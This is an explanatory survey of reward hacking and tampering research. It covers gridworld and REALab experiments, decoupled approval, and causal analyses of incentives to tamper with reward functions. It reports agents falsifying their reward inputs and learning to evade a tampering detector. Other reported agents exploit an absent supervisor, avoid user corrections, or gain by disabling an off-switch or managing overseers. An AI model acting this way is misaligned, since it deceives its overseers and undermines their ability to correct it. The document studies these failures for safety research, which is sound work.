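The proofs also don't show that training produces an agent whose aim is reward. A program rewarded for cleaning may have learned habits that make floors clean without learning to predict the reward, and it could ignore a box even after discovering it. Whether trained models pursue reward is an empirical question that researchers later studied in language models. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't show how to train a system to value clean floors when its feedback comes from a sensor.

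## 2016 to 2020: learning from a reward signal the agent can corrupt

A designer can write a concern for clean floors into the utility function of an idealised agent. But a robot that has to learn its task from a sensor may get false readings, and its own actions may have caused them. From 2016, researchers studied what an agent can still learn from such readings. They proved that no method works in every case, identified extra information that helps, and trained agents in small simulated worlds where tampering was possible.

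### Reward hacking, gaming and tampering

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used the term "reward hacking" for several kinds of failure. An agent might find a buffer overflow (a bug that lets data spill into the wrong part of memory) in its reward function and exploit it to get an extremely high reward. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make more messes to clean up. In an older experiment, a genetic algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

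The robot that makes messes exploits its reward function as written, while the agent that uses the overflow interferes with the calculation of its reward. In 2017 researchers did not yet have settled names for these two cases. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, called both "reward corruption". Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, used "reward gaming" even for an agent that puts a bucket over its head so that it can't see dry plants.

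Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divided reward hacking into gaming and tampering, taking the second term from Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In a well-known case of gaming, an agent playing the video game CoastRunners steered its boat in circles around a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy would have. An agent can tamper with the feedback that trains the reward function, the observations the function receives, its code, or the memory that holds its result. In Super Mario World, for example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score.

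The two problems need different remedies. A better reward function would stop the boat from circling, but it would not stop an agent from overwriting the function's output. Preventing that requires more secure software and hardware, and some protection for the people or data that supply the feedback. Under this distinction, the bucket counts as tampering because it falsifies the reward function's input.

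Usage of "reward hacking" still varies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined it as optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward function and performing poorly on the true one. Their definition does not mention interference. They call a substitute "unhackable" if a policy that scores better on it can never score worse on the true function. This is nearly impossible when every policy is available, including random ones, because the two functions must then rank all policies alike or one of them must be constant. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses the term more broadly and includes experiments on tampering in its account of reward hacking.

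### A false reading in the shower

The formal model in Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper is a Markov decision process with one addition, a corruption function. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which measures what the designer wants. The corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In most states the two rewards may be equal. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose that the house has three places where the robot can stay as long as it likes:

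| State | True reward per step | Observed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises observed reward will settle in the shower. Over 100 steps, it observes a reward of 100 but earns a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 90 in the kitchen. Its regret is therefore 90, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew everything about the house from the start.

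More experience won't correct the mistake, because the shower gives a reading of 1 every time, whereas ordinary noise averages out over many visits. The robot can't change the true reward function or the corruption function, so its standard is fixed and external in the textbook sense. It goes wrong because it can choose to stand in the one place where the reading is false.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

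Everitt and colleagues first asked what an agent can achieve if the designer assumes nothing about the corruption. They supposed that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that any true reward function may occur with any corruption function. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of all the resulting worlds, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \text{ in } \mathcal M \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\big(\text{worst-case regret of } \pi' \text{ in } \mathcal M\big)$$

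So in its worst case, even the cleverest agent loses at least half as much as the worst possible agent does.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that looks the same to the agent. In the mirror image of the house, every true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$, so the hall is worth 0.7, the kitchen 0.1 and the shower 1. The corruption also changes, so that the robot still observes 0.3, 0.9 and 1. The shower reading is now correct and the other two are false. Because the robot observes the same rewards in both houses, it cannot tell which one it is in and must behave the same way in both.

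| Where the robot stays | Regret per step, first house | Regret per step, mirror house |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shower | 0.9 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 0.9, so every choice has a regret of at least 0.45 in one of the houses. The best the robot can do is split its time equally between the kitchen and the shower, which gives it a regret of 0.45 a step in both houses. The general proof applies the same reasoning to the pair of worlds with the largest possible regret.

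The result is not surprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because the theorem allows worlds where observed reward is unrelated to true reward. In practice, it means that a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume something about how the feedback can go wrong.

The natural assumption that only a few states are corrupt isn't enough for the robot to tell whether the shower is really worth 1 or only looks that way. If it knows that at most one of its three states is corrupt, it can rule out the mirror house, where two are, but the shower's true value remains uncertain.

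Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can still do badly if it treats observed reward as evidence about true reward, instead of as the thing to maximise. Such an agent has the right aim, but no data showing which readings to distrust. They limited the number of corrupt states, made high true rewards common and let the agent stay in any state it chose. With two or more states possibly corrupt, they could still construct sets of worlds where both kinds of agent do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret approaches 0.9 a step.

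### Hearing about the shower from the kitchen

The robot can learn the shower's reward only in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state may receive information about the reward of another. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it ought to stand in the shower.

Suppose that the robot can get a report on every state from every state:

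| Where the robot is | Report on the hall | Report on the kitchen | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only the diagonal of this table, which contains 0.3, 0.9 and 1. A robot that sees the whole table has three reports of the shower's reward, and two of them are 0. If at most one state is corrupt, the two matching reports must be right.

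If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can find a state's true reward by majority vote when it can observe that reward from more than $2q$ states. A single report is enough if it comes from a state that the designer has made safe, such as the laboratory. If every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can travel between all of them, it can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time. If the agent maximises expected true reward, its average regret per step will then fall towards zero.

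Reports can come from a supervisor, who can evaluate situations while the robot is back in the laboratory, or from stories, which describe the value of events happening somewhere else. An agent can also infer what people want by watching them act, but this mostly gives it information about states close to its current one. If it misperceives people's actions in one state and has no evidence about that state from elsewhere, it can still conclude that the corrupt state is the best.

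All this works only if the errors depend on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. If the robot's owner wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the robot will hear the same mistake in every room, and taking a vote won't correct it. The model also assumes that the corruption function is fixed. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens if the agent's actions can change it, for instance by building a delusion box.

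### Settling for a good enough reward

Where decoupled feedback isn't available, an agent can reduce its risk by not insisting on the highest reward it has seen. A "quantilising" agent, an idea Everitt and colleagues took from the researcher Jessica Taylor, explores every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If many states are good and few are corrupt, it will probably pick a good one. With the best threshold, and with high rewards as common as in the earlier negative result, its average regret is at most

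$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of states. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

A test of the idea used a simulated grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good tiles. The corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The good tiles gave 0.9, and every other tile gave 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. With four good tiles, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.009, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents observed about as much reward, but their true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77.

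With only one good tile, the agents' true reward ranged from 0.38 at the lowest threshold to 0.05 at the highest. This is odd, because no tile had an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) should have left the agent choosing between the same two tiles. The result for four good tiles fits the theory well, but the paper doesn't explain the result for one.

### Worlds with a hidden score

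The same year, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. Each world has a reward function that the agent observes and a "performance function" that it doesn't. The performance function represents the designer's performance measure. In four of the worlds, two standard neural-network learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, learned to get a high reward while scoring badly on the performance function.

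| World | What the agent observes | What the hidden score adds | What both programs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction | Only progress round the track counts | To go back and forth over an arrow |
| Tomato watering | Points for every plant that looks watered | Only plants that really are watered count | To use the bucket |
| Absent supervisor | A penalty of 30 for crossing a forbidden tile, but only if the supervisor is there | The penalty always applies | To take the short cut when the supervisor is away |
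| Side effects | 50 points for reaching a goal, less 1 per step | A penalty for pushing a box where it can't be moved back | To push the box out of the way |

The difference in reward can be very small. In the side-effects world, pushing the box into a corner earns 45 points and going round the safe way earns 43, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). On the hidden score, which measures what the designer wants, the first route earns 35 and the second earns 43. An agent that maximises reward will therefore lose 8 points on the hidden score to gain 2 points of reward.

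Only the tomato world involves tampering. Each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at each step, so an agent doing the task as intended has to keep walking round to water them. If an agent steps into the square with the bucket, all the plants look watered. A learner that explores at random will soon come across that square.

Leike and colleagues trained each program 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable. They did not find the failures surprising, since neither program had any means of avoiding them. They also discussed whether the test was unfair. In the tomato world, an agent with no other information can't tell the bucket from a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, so it has no reason to avoid the bucket. The no-free-lunch theorem describes the same difficulty.

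In another of the worlds, the agent's success depended on its learning rule. The agent can collect a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink whisky worth 5, after which it moves at random 90 per cent of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because its learning rule, a form of Q-learning, estimates what the best actions would earn after the drink, as if the agent could still carry them out. With Sarsa, which estimates what the agent's actual behaviour earns, it learned to avoid the whisky. Rainbow's mistake resembles that of the "ignorant" agent in the 2016 model of self-modification.

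### Rewards made of blocks

In the tomato world, the designers added a special square that falsifies the agent's view. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) instead wanted tampering to follow from the ordinary physics of a simulated world. REALab is a three-dimensional environment where an agent collects apples, with no separate channel for reward. A program encodes the reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent receives whatever that distance is when it next reads the blocks.

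The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks. To give a reward of 1, the program places the second block one unit from the first. If the agent then carries the second block away until the distance is 50, it receives a reward of 50 at that step, and the program puts the block back. Moving the first block has a lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the second block relative to the first one's original position. If the agent moves the first block 50 units directly away from the second, every later reading is 50 too high.

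The underlying model extends the one from 2017. At each step, the agent takes an action and may submit a query, $k$. The supervisor answers with feedback $\delta(s,k)$, and the agent receives a version that the new state of the world may have corrupted. An ordinary reinforcement learner always asks about the action it has just taken. The model assumes that the supervisor's answers are accurate before any corruption, which separates tampering from gaming.

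In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, but collecting it ends the episode. The agent should therefore pick up the small apples first, then stand on a sensor that unlocks the door. Agents that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, because moving a block changed the reading far more than collecting an apple did.

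### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a two-part method that removes the gain from moving the blocks without detecting the movement.

First, the supervisor gives approval instead of reward. An approval score measures how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only needs to maximise the next score. Such an agent has no reason to cross a room to reach the blocks, because the steps on the way bring no approval, but it will still grab a block within reach.

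Second, the agent asks about one action and takes another. At each step:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its present policy, one to take and one to ask about. They may happen to be the same.
2. It takes the first action, which may move the blocks.
3. The supervisor scores the second action, and the score reaches the agent through the blocks.
4. The agent makes the second action more or less likely in future, depending on the score it received.

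Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny world that has two actions. Call them "work", which deserves an approval of 1, and "tamper", which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes through. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it draws the two actions separately, there are four possible results:

| Action taken | Action asked about | True approval | Score received |
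|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

If each action has a probability of one half, the average score is 6 for questions about working and 5 for questions about tampering. Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so they still differ by 1, as the true approvals do. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the averages are $1 + 10p$ and $10p$, which also differ by 1. The agent therefore learns to work, even though it sometimes tampers and receives inflated scores when it does.

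The same argument works for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy $\pi$ in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ that makes the action $k$ more likely, by an amount proportional to its score. If $c$ is what tampering adds to the score, the average adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

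The sum splits this way because $c$ depends on the action taken and not on $k$. The last factor is always zero, since an agent can't make all its actions more likely at once. This leaves the adjustment the agent would have made without tampering.

With Q-learning, drawing the actions separately isn't quite enough, because the policy changes during training. In periods when the agent often tampers, it also often asks about tampering, so tampering receives a disproportionate share of the inflated scores. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent seldom asks about. They ran each version 100 times in the two-action world and counted the runs in which the agent favoured working for more than 80 per cent of the steps. This happened in 98 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none when the agent asked about the action it had taken.

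### Results with the blocks

The researchers then compared several agents on the task with the locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the score an agent received ever differed from the true one by more than 10, so accidental collisions with the blocks could count too.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
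| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reward, sent by a channel the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Approval alone accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary reward, cutting tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. It also gave the agents much better guidance. The "supervisor" was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so part of the agents' success came from that earlier training.

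The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector, another neural network, caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The approval network did not check for tampering, so the decoupled agents had no detector to evade.

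In a second task, where agents had to collect some objects and avoid others, every approval agent tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes, whether or not its feedback was decoupled. The approval network had learned to give tampering low approval, so this task is weak evidence about decoupling. The effect of decoupling was clearer in a test on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of ten states each. Decoupled agents reached at least 80 per cent of the approver's true score in all of these worlds, compared with 35 per cent of them for agents that asked for feedback on the action they took.

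The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that tampering adds the same amount to the answer whatever the agent asks about. This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score for questions about themselves. Suppose that an assistant flatters its user, and the user comes to like flattery. Later questions about flattery will get higher scores, but questions about checking the user's accounts won't, so the comparison between them changes. The method worked in REALab even though the assumption isn't strictly true there. The researchers suspected that it would tolerate self-aggrandizing actions if the agent rarely tried them, but they left the proof to future work.

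The supervisor's job is also harder, because judging an action that nobody took requires imagining its consequences. The agents in these experiments trained for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could judge one by one.

### From small worlds to larger systems

Failures are easy to recognise in a small world because its designer can calculate the true score and compare it with the reward the agent received. With a real assistant, nobody has a perfect record of what the user wanted before the assistant influenced them. Small worlds are therefore well suited to testing whether a learning method rewards tampering when the agent can easily find a way to tamper.

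These experiments are much less informative about how often tampering will happen elsewhere. In REALab, an agent can collect all the apples without knowing that the blocks can move. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. But an assistant that talks to its user all day can't avoid influencing the person who rates it. The ease of tampering also depends on how much a single action can do. An agent that controls a body one small movement at a time may need a long sequence to disturb its feedback, while one that gives instructions to other programs may need only one instruction.

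Kumar and colleagues treat tampering in REALab as a reason to be very wary of using a method where more is at stake. A method that doesn't lead to tampering there may still fail against kinds of tampering that REALab's two blocks can't represent, such as changing a person's opinion about one particular action or altering the agent's own code.

Researchers have since tested language models, which are much larger than A2C or Rainbow, on the 2017 gridworlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the grids as text and tells the model what it is and which moves it can make, but nothing about the goal, the rewards or safety. This partly guards against models having already read about the gridworlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* explains the layout and mechanics of five gridworlds, but the agent must learn from experience what is dangerous.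 It also recasts the five problems as office and programming work, including a database migration and a compliance review.

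## 2019 to 2022: when reward tampering pays and which designs remove the incentive

Decoupled approval kept the agent from gaining by tampering in REALab by changing how it learned from its feedback. A more general approach is to ask what an agent is trying to maximise, and whether tampering could ever help it do so, however capable it becomes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, first released in 2019) applies this approach to several designs, using causal diagrams and one small world.

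### Rocks, diamonds and a faulty reward function

In this world, an agent moves around a grid and pushes objects by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The reward function has two parameters, each of which is either +1 or −1:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The reward parameters for diamonds and rocks each have a tile, and a parameter's sign flips when the agent stands on its tile. A user on another tile sets the parameters to their correct values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, when the agent visits. Both start with the wrong sign.

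The intended reward is what the correct parameters would give. The implemented reward function uses the current parameters, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. At the start, a rock in the goal area has an intended reward of −1 and an observed reward of 1.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as violating the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to end up matching the intended one. In their example, the conditions are that the agent does not step on the parameter tiles or walk around the user. An agent can therefore tamper by avoiding a correction as well as by changing a parameter itself.

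Once the objects are in place, the agent's main options give the following rewards at every step:

| Option | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set both parameters to +1 | One diamond, two rocks | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Keep the wrong function | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Accept the correction | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to +1. It can avoid the user and step on the diamond tile, or it can visit the user, whose correction sets the diamond parameter to +1, and then step on the rock tile to return the rock parameter to +1. This assumes the goal area has room for all three objects. If it had room for only two, the rocks alone would bring in the maximum reward, and the agent would only need to avoid the user.

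Both kinds of tampering score worse on the intended reward than doing nothing, which scores 0. Keeping the wrong function is worse than rewriting it.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

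In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent's action $A_1$ can affect both the positions of the objects, $S_2$, and the parameters, $\Theta_2$. Both affect the next reward, $R_2$, so the diagram contains two paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by moving objects, which is the path through $S_2$. The path through $\Theta_2$ is tampering. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe a similar pair of paths for a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The system can choose posts that suit a reader's opinions, or it can change the reader's opinions so that later posts get more clicks.

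Something can be a means to reward only if the agent can affect it and it can affect the reward. If no path leads from a decision through the parameters to a reward, the agent has no incentive to control the parameters, however intelligent it is.

A path in the diagram doesn't prove that an incentive is present, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. If the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the diagram would still contain the path through $\Theta_2$, but the agent would gain nothing by using it. A diagram can rule out an incentive only if it is accurate, since every missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

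Sometimes an item affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions. A camera image, for example, may affect the reward only by helping the agent decide where to go. The agent's only incentive to change the image is then to make it more informative.

### Judging the future by the present function

One way to remove the path through the parameters is to have the agent score predicted futures by the reward function it has now, as Schmidhuber proposed for his Gödel machine. At step $k$, such a "current-reward-function" agent changes the sum it maximises:

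$$\text{from} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

The agent can't affect $\Theta_k$, which is already set when it acts, but it can affect its later reward function, and therefore its later behavior. It might bring in rocks today and take them out tomorrow, after its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two ways of planning for it.

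A "TI-considering" agent takes into account the effects of later changes to its reward function, and a "TI-ignoring" agent doesn't. They correspond to the "realistic" and "ignorant" agents in the 2016 proofs by Everitt and colleagues.

Both start with a function that gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and they score each possible change by that function:

| Change to the function | What the agent would later collect | Score if TI-considering | Score if TI-ignoring |
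|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Agent sets both parameters to +1 | One diamond, two rocks | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| User corrects both parameters | One diamond | −1 | 2 |

The TI-considering agent therefore avoids the parameter tiles and the user, and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to collect two rocks in every case, so it takes the direct route towards them. A wall beside its starting square makes that route pass through the user, who corrects the reward function. The agent's function now rewards diamonds, so it collects the diamond.

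This good result depends partly on the layout, because a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or seek out the user. If the direct route missed the user, the agent would collect rocks indefinitely.

Some standard learning methods may already plan in one of these ways. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning is naturally TI-ignoring, while some versions of Sarsa are TI-considering. Kaddour and colleagues report a similar difference in agents whose actions a person can override. Q-learning ignores the possibility of an override, but evolutionary methods, which select whole policies by their results, favour agents that disable their off-switch.

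### Learning what the user wants

Two other designs can plan for a correction. A direct-learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it doesn't know, and treats the user's behaviour as evidence of what that reward is. If it knows the user is reliable, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. It would ignore a source it knew to be unreliable.

Such an agent needs a model of how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. It can't learn this model from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. If the designer's model leaves out the possibility that the agent influenced the user's answer, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from that answer.

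A counterfactual agent maximises the reward function it would have had under a fixed, harmless policy. Suppose this policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Stepping on a parameter tile wouldn't help, because that can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

| Design | What it does | Score by the function it finally maximises | Intended reward |
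|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, TI-ignoring | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

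Everitt and colleagues generalise these results in five claims, most of which depend on three conditions. The reward function must be *private*, so that nothing in the world responds to it except through the agent's actions. It must be *uninformative*, so that it tells the agent nothing about how the world will change. And it must be *state-based*, so that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the function's own later parameters. The claims are:

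1. A standard agent may have an incentive to tamper with its implemented reward function.
2. If the function meets all three conditions, the only incentive that a TI-considering agent can have regarding it is to preserve it.
3. If the function is private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it.
4. If the user's data meet three similar conditions, the only incentive that a direct-learning agent can have regarding the data is to make them more informative about the intended function.
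5. If the function meets all three conditions, the only incentive that a counterfactual agent can have regarding it is to make it more informative about what it would have been under the harmless policy.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these conditions can fail in fairly ordinary situations. The first two cases below come from Everitt and colleagues, and the others are simple constructions.

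| Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The function is private | Other agents can read it, so the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate |
| The function is uninformative | The user's reaction to a change reveals something useful, so the agent makes a change to see the reaction |
| The function is state-based | The function gives a bonus for having a high rock parameter |
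| The user's data are private | The user's spoken answer also opens a voice-controlled door, so the agent tries to get that answer |
| The user's data are uninformative about how the world will change | A user who wants diamonds also goes out and moves them, so the answer helps the agent predict where they will be |
| Rewards do not depend on the data | The user values saying "well done", so the agent has a reason to obtain the words themselves |

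Even when every condition holds, the claims also allow some unpleasant behaviour. For example, a direct-learning agent with an incentive to get better information might interrogate the user by force.

A counterfactual agent may ignore a genuine correction. Suppose the agent blocks a doorway with a diamond and the user tells it to stop. Under the harmless policy, the agent would have stayed beside the user and left the doorway clear. The user would then never have given that instruction, so the agent may disregard it.

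Everitt and colleagues suggest combining designs to deal with this. An agent could learn about the intended function in one of these ways, but be TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. It would then have no incentive to stop the user from replacing a learning process that caused trouble.

### Fake diamonds

In a second version of the world, the reward is the number of diamonds in the agent's latest camera view of the goal area. The camera covers the four squares above and to the right of the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by visiting a special tile, like taping a picture to the lens. There is only one real diamond, so the agent earns 1 per step without tampering but can earn up to 4 with four fake diamonds.

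This is input tampering, and current-reward-function planning doesn't help, because the present function will also count four fake diamonds as four diamonds.

An agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with the reward function's camera if it has a separate camera of its own, because it can then tamper without losing any information. If they share a camera, tampering with it stops the agent from seeing where it is going.

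One remedy, as in Dewey's proposal, is a reward function that depends on the full history, so it can withhold reward from an agent that has visited the fake-diamond tile. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward only that policy. In this world, the function would reward an agent only for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. But a designer who could write that function could just as easily program the behaviour directly.

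A history-based reward function also can't prevent an agent from replacing it. It might give a very low reward for stepping on a parameter tile, but the new function would determine the reward from then on.

The other remedy follows Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped four fake diamonds to its lens can still believe there is only one real diamond, and its reward then stays at 1. It also has a reason to keep track of the real diamond. In this world, trying to add a fifth fake clears the lens, and an agent that had forgotten where the real diamond was would then make bad predictions.

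The reward function has to interpret these beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90 per cent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order, the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function will interpret it as 10 per cent. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to keep its world model unchanged, even if that stops it from learning. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive, provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

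### A standard that the agent protects from everyone

The textbook rule forbids an agent to change its performance standard to fit its own behaviour. An agent breaks this rule directly when it steps on a parameter tile, and indirectly when it manipulates the user into making the same change. Input tampering, as in the example of the taxi that enters its own tips, doesn't break the rule.

The TI-considering agent also obeys the rule as written, since it never alters its standard. But it has the lowest intended reward of the five designs, because its standard was wrong at the start and the agent keeps the user from correcting it. The rule needs to allow legitimate corrections and stop the agent from deciding which ones occur.

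*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that treat their goals as settled. For almost any such goal, a person's power to override the agent is a risk, so the agent gains if people become less likely to use it. A goal that includes human welfare would rule out killing everyone, but it might not rule out managing the few people who hold the override. The incentive can reverse if the agent is uncertain about its goal and expects people's interventions to be informative, as a direct-learning agent does. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are.

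Keeping the agent away from its reward process would also help. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that agents must be unable to gain control of their reward signals. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will keep working as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the incentive. A designer can do both, and the isolation then provides some protection if an assumption behind the incentive argument is false.

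### Rigging and influence

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it may be able to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the goal that parent recommends, either "banker" or "doctor". Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child would do better with the banker's goal.

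A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the reward function that it will learn on average. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and from any point in the agent's history,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{learned}} \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{learned}} \mid \pi']$$

It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. If $h$ is the agent's complete history and $\mu$ is one possible environment, then

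$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can change how much it knows about $\mu$, but they can't change which reward function goes with each $\mu$. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenceable. Which of these applies to the child depends on what the parents might say:

| What the parents might say | The learning process |
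|---|---|
| Both will give the same answer, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable, because the odds are the same for both parents but the choice of parent can still change the answer |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" | Riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask |

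Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases in a small grid, where an agent had to visit a parent to get an answer and each move reduced its total reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked to her and back before collecting the banker's reward, and finished with 9.5. Going straight to the reward would have given it 9.9, but it would fully adopt the banker's goal only after hearing the answer.

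When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. It stayed undecided and collected the banker's reward. This gave it an expected score of 4.9 by its own uncertain standard, but its score by the correct standard was −0.1. Like the TI-considering agent, it did badly because it avoided a correction.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent now benefits from losing, which is much easier than winning.

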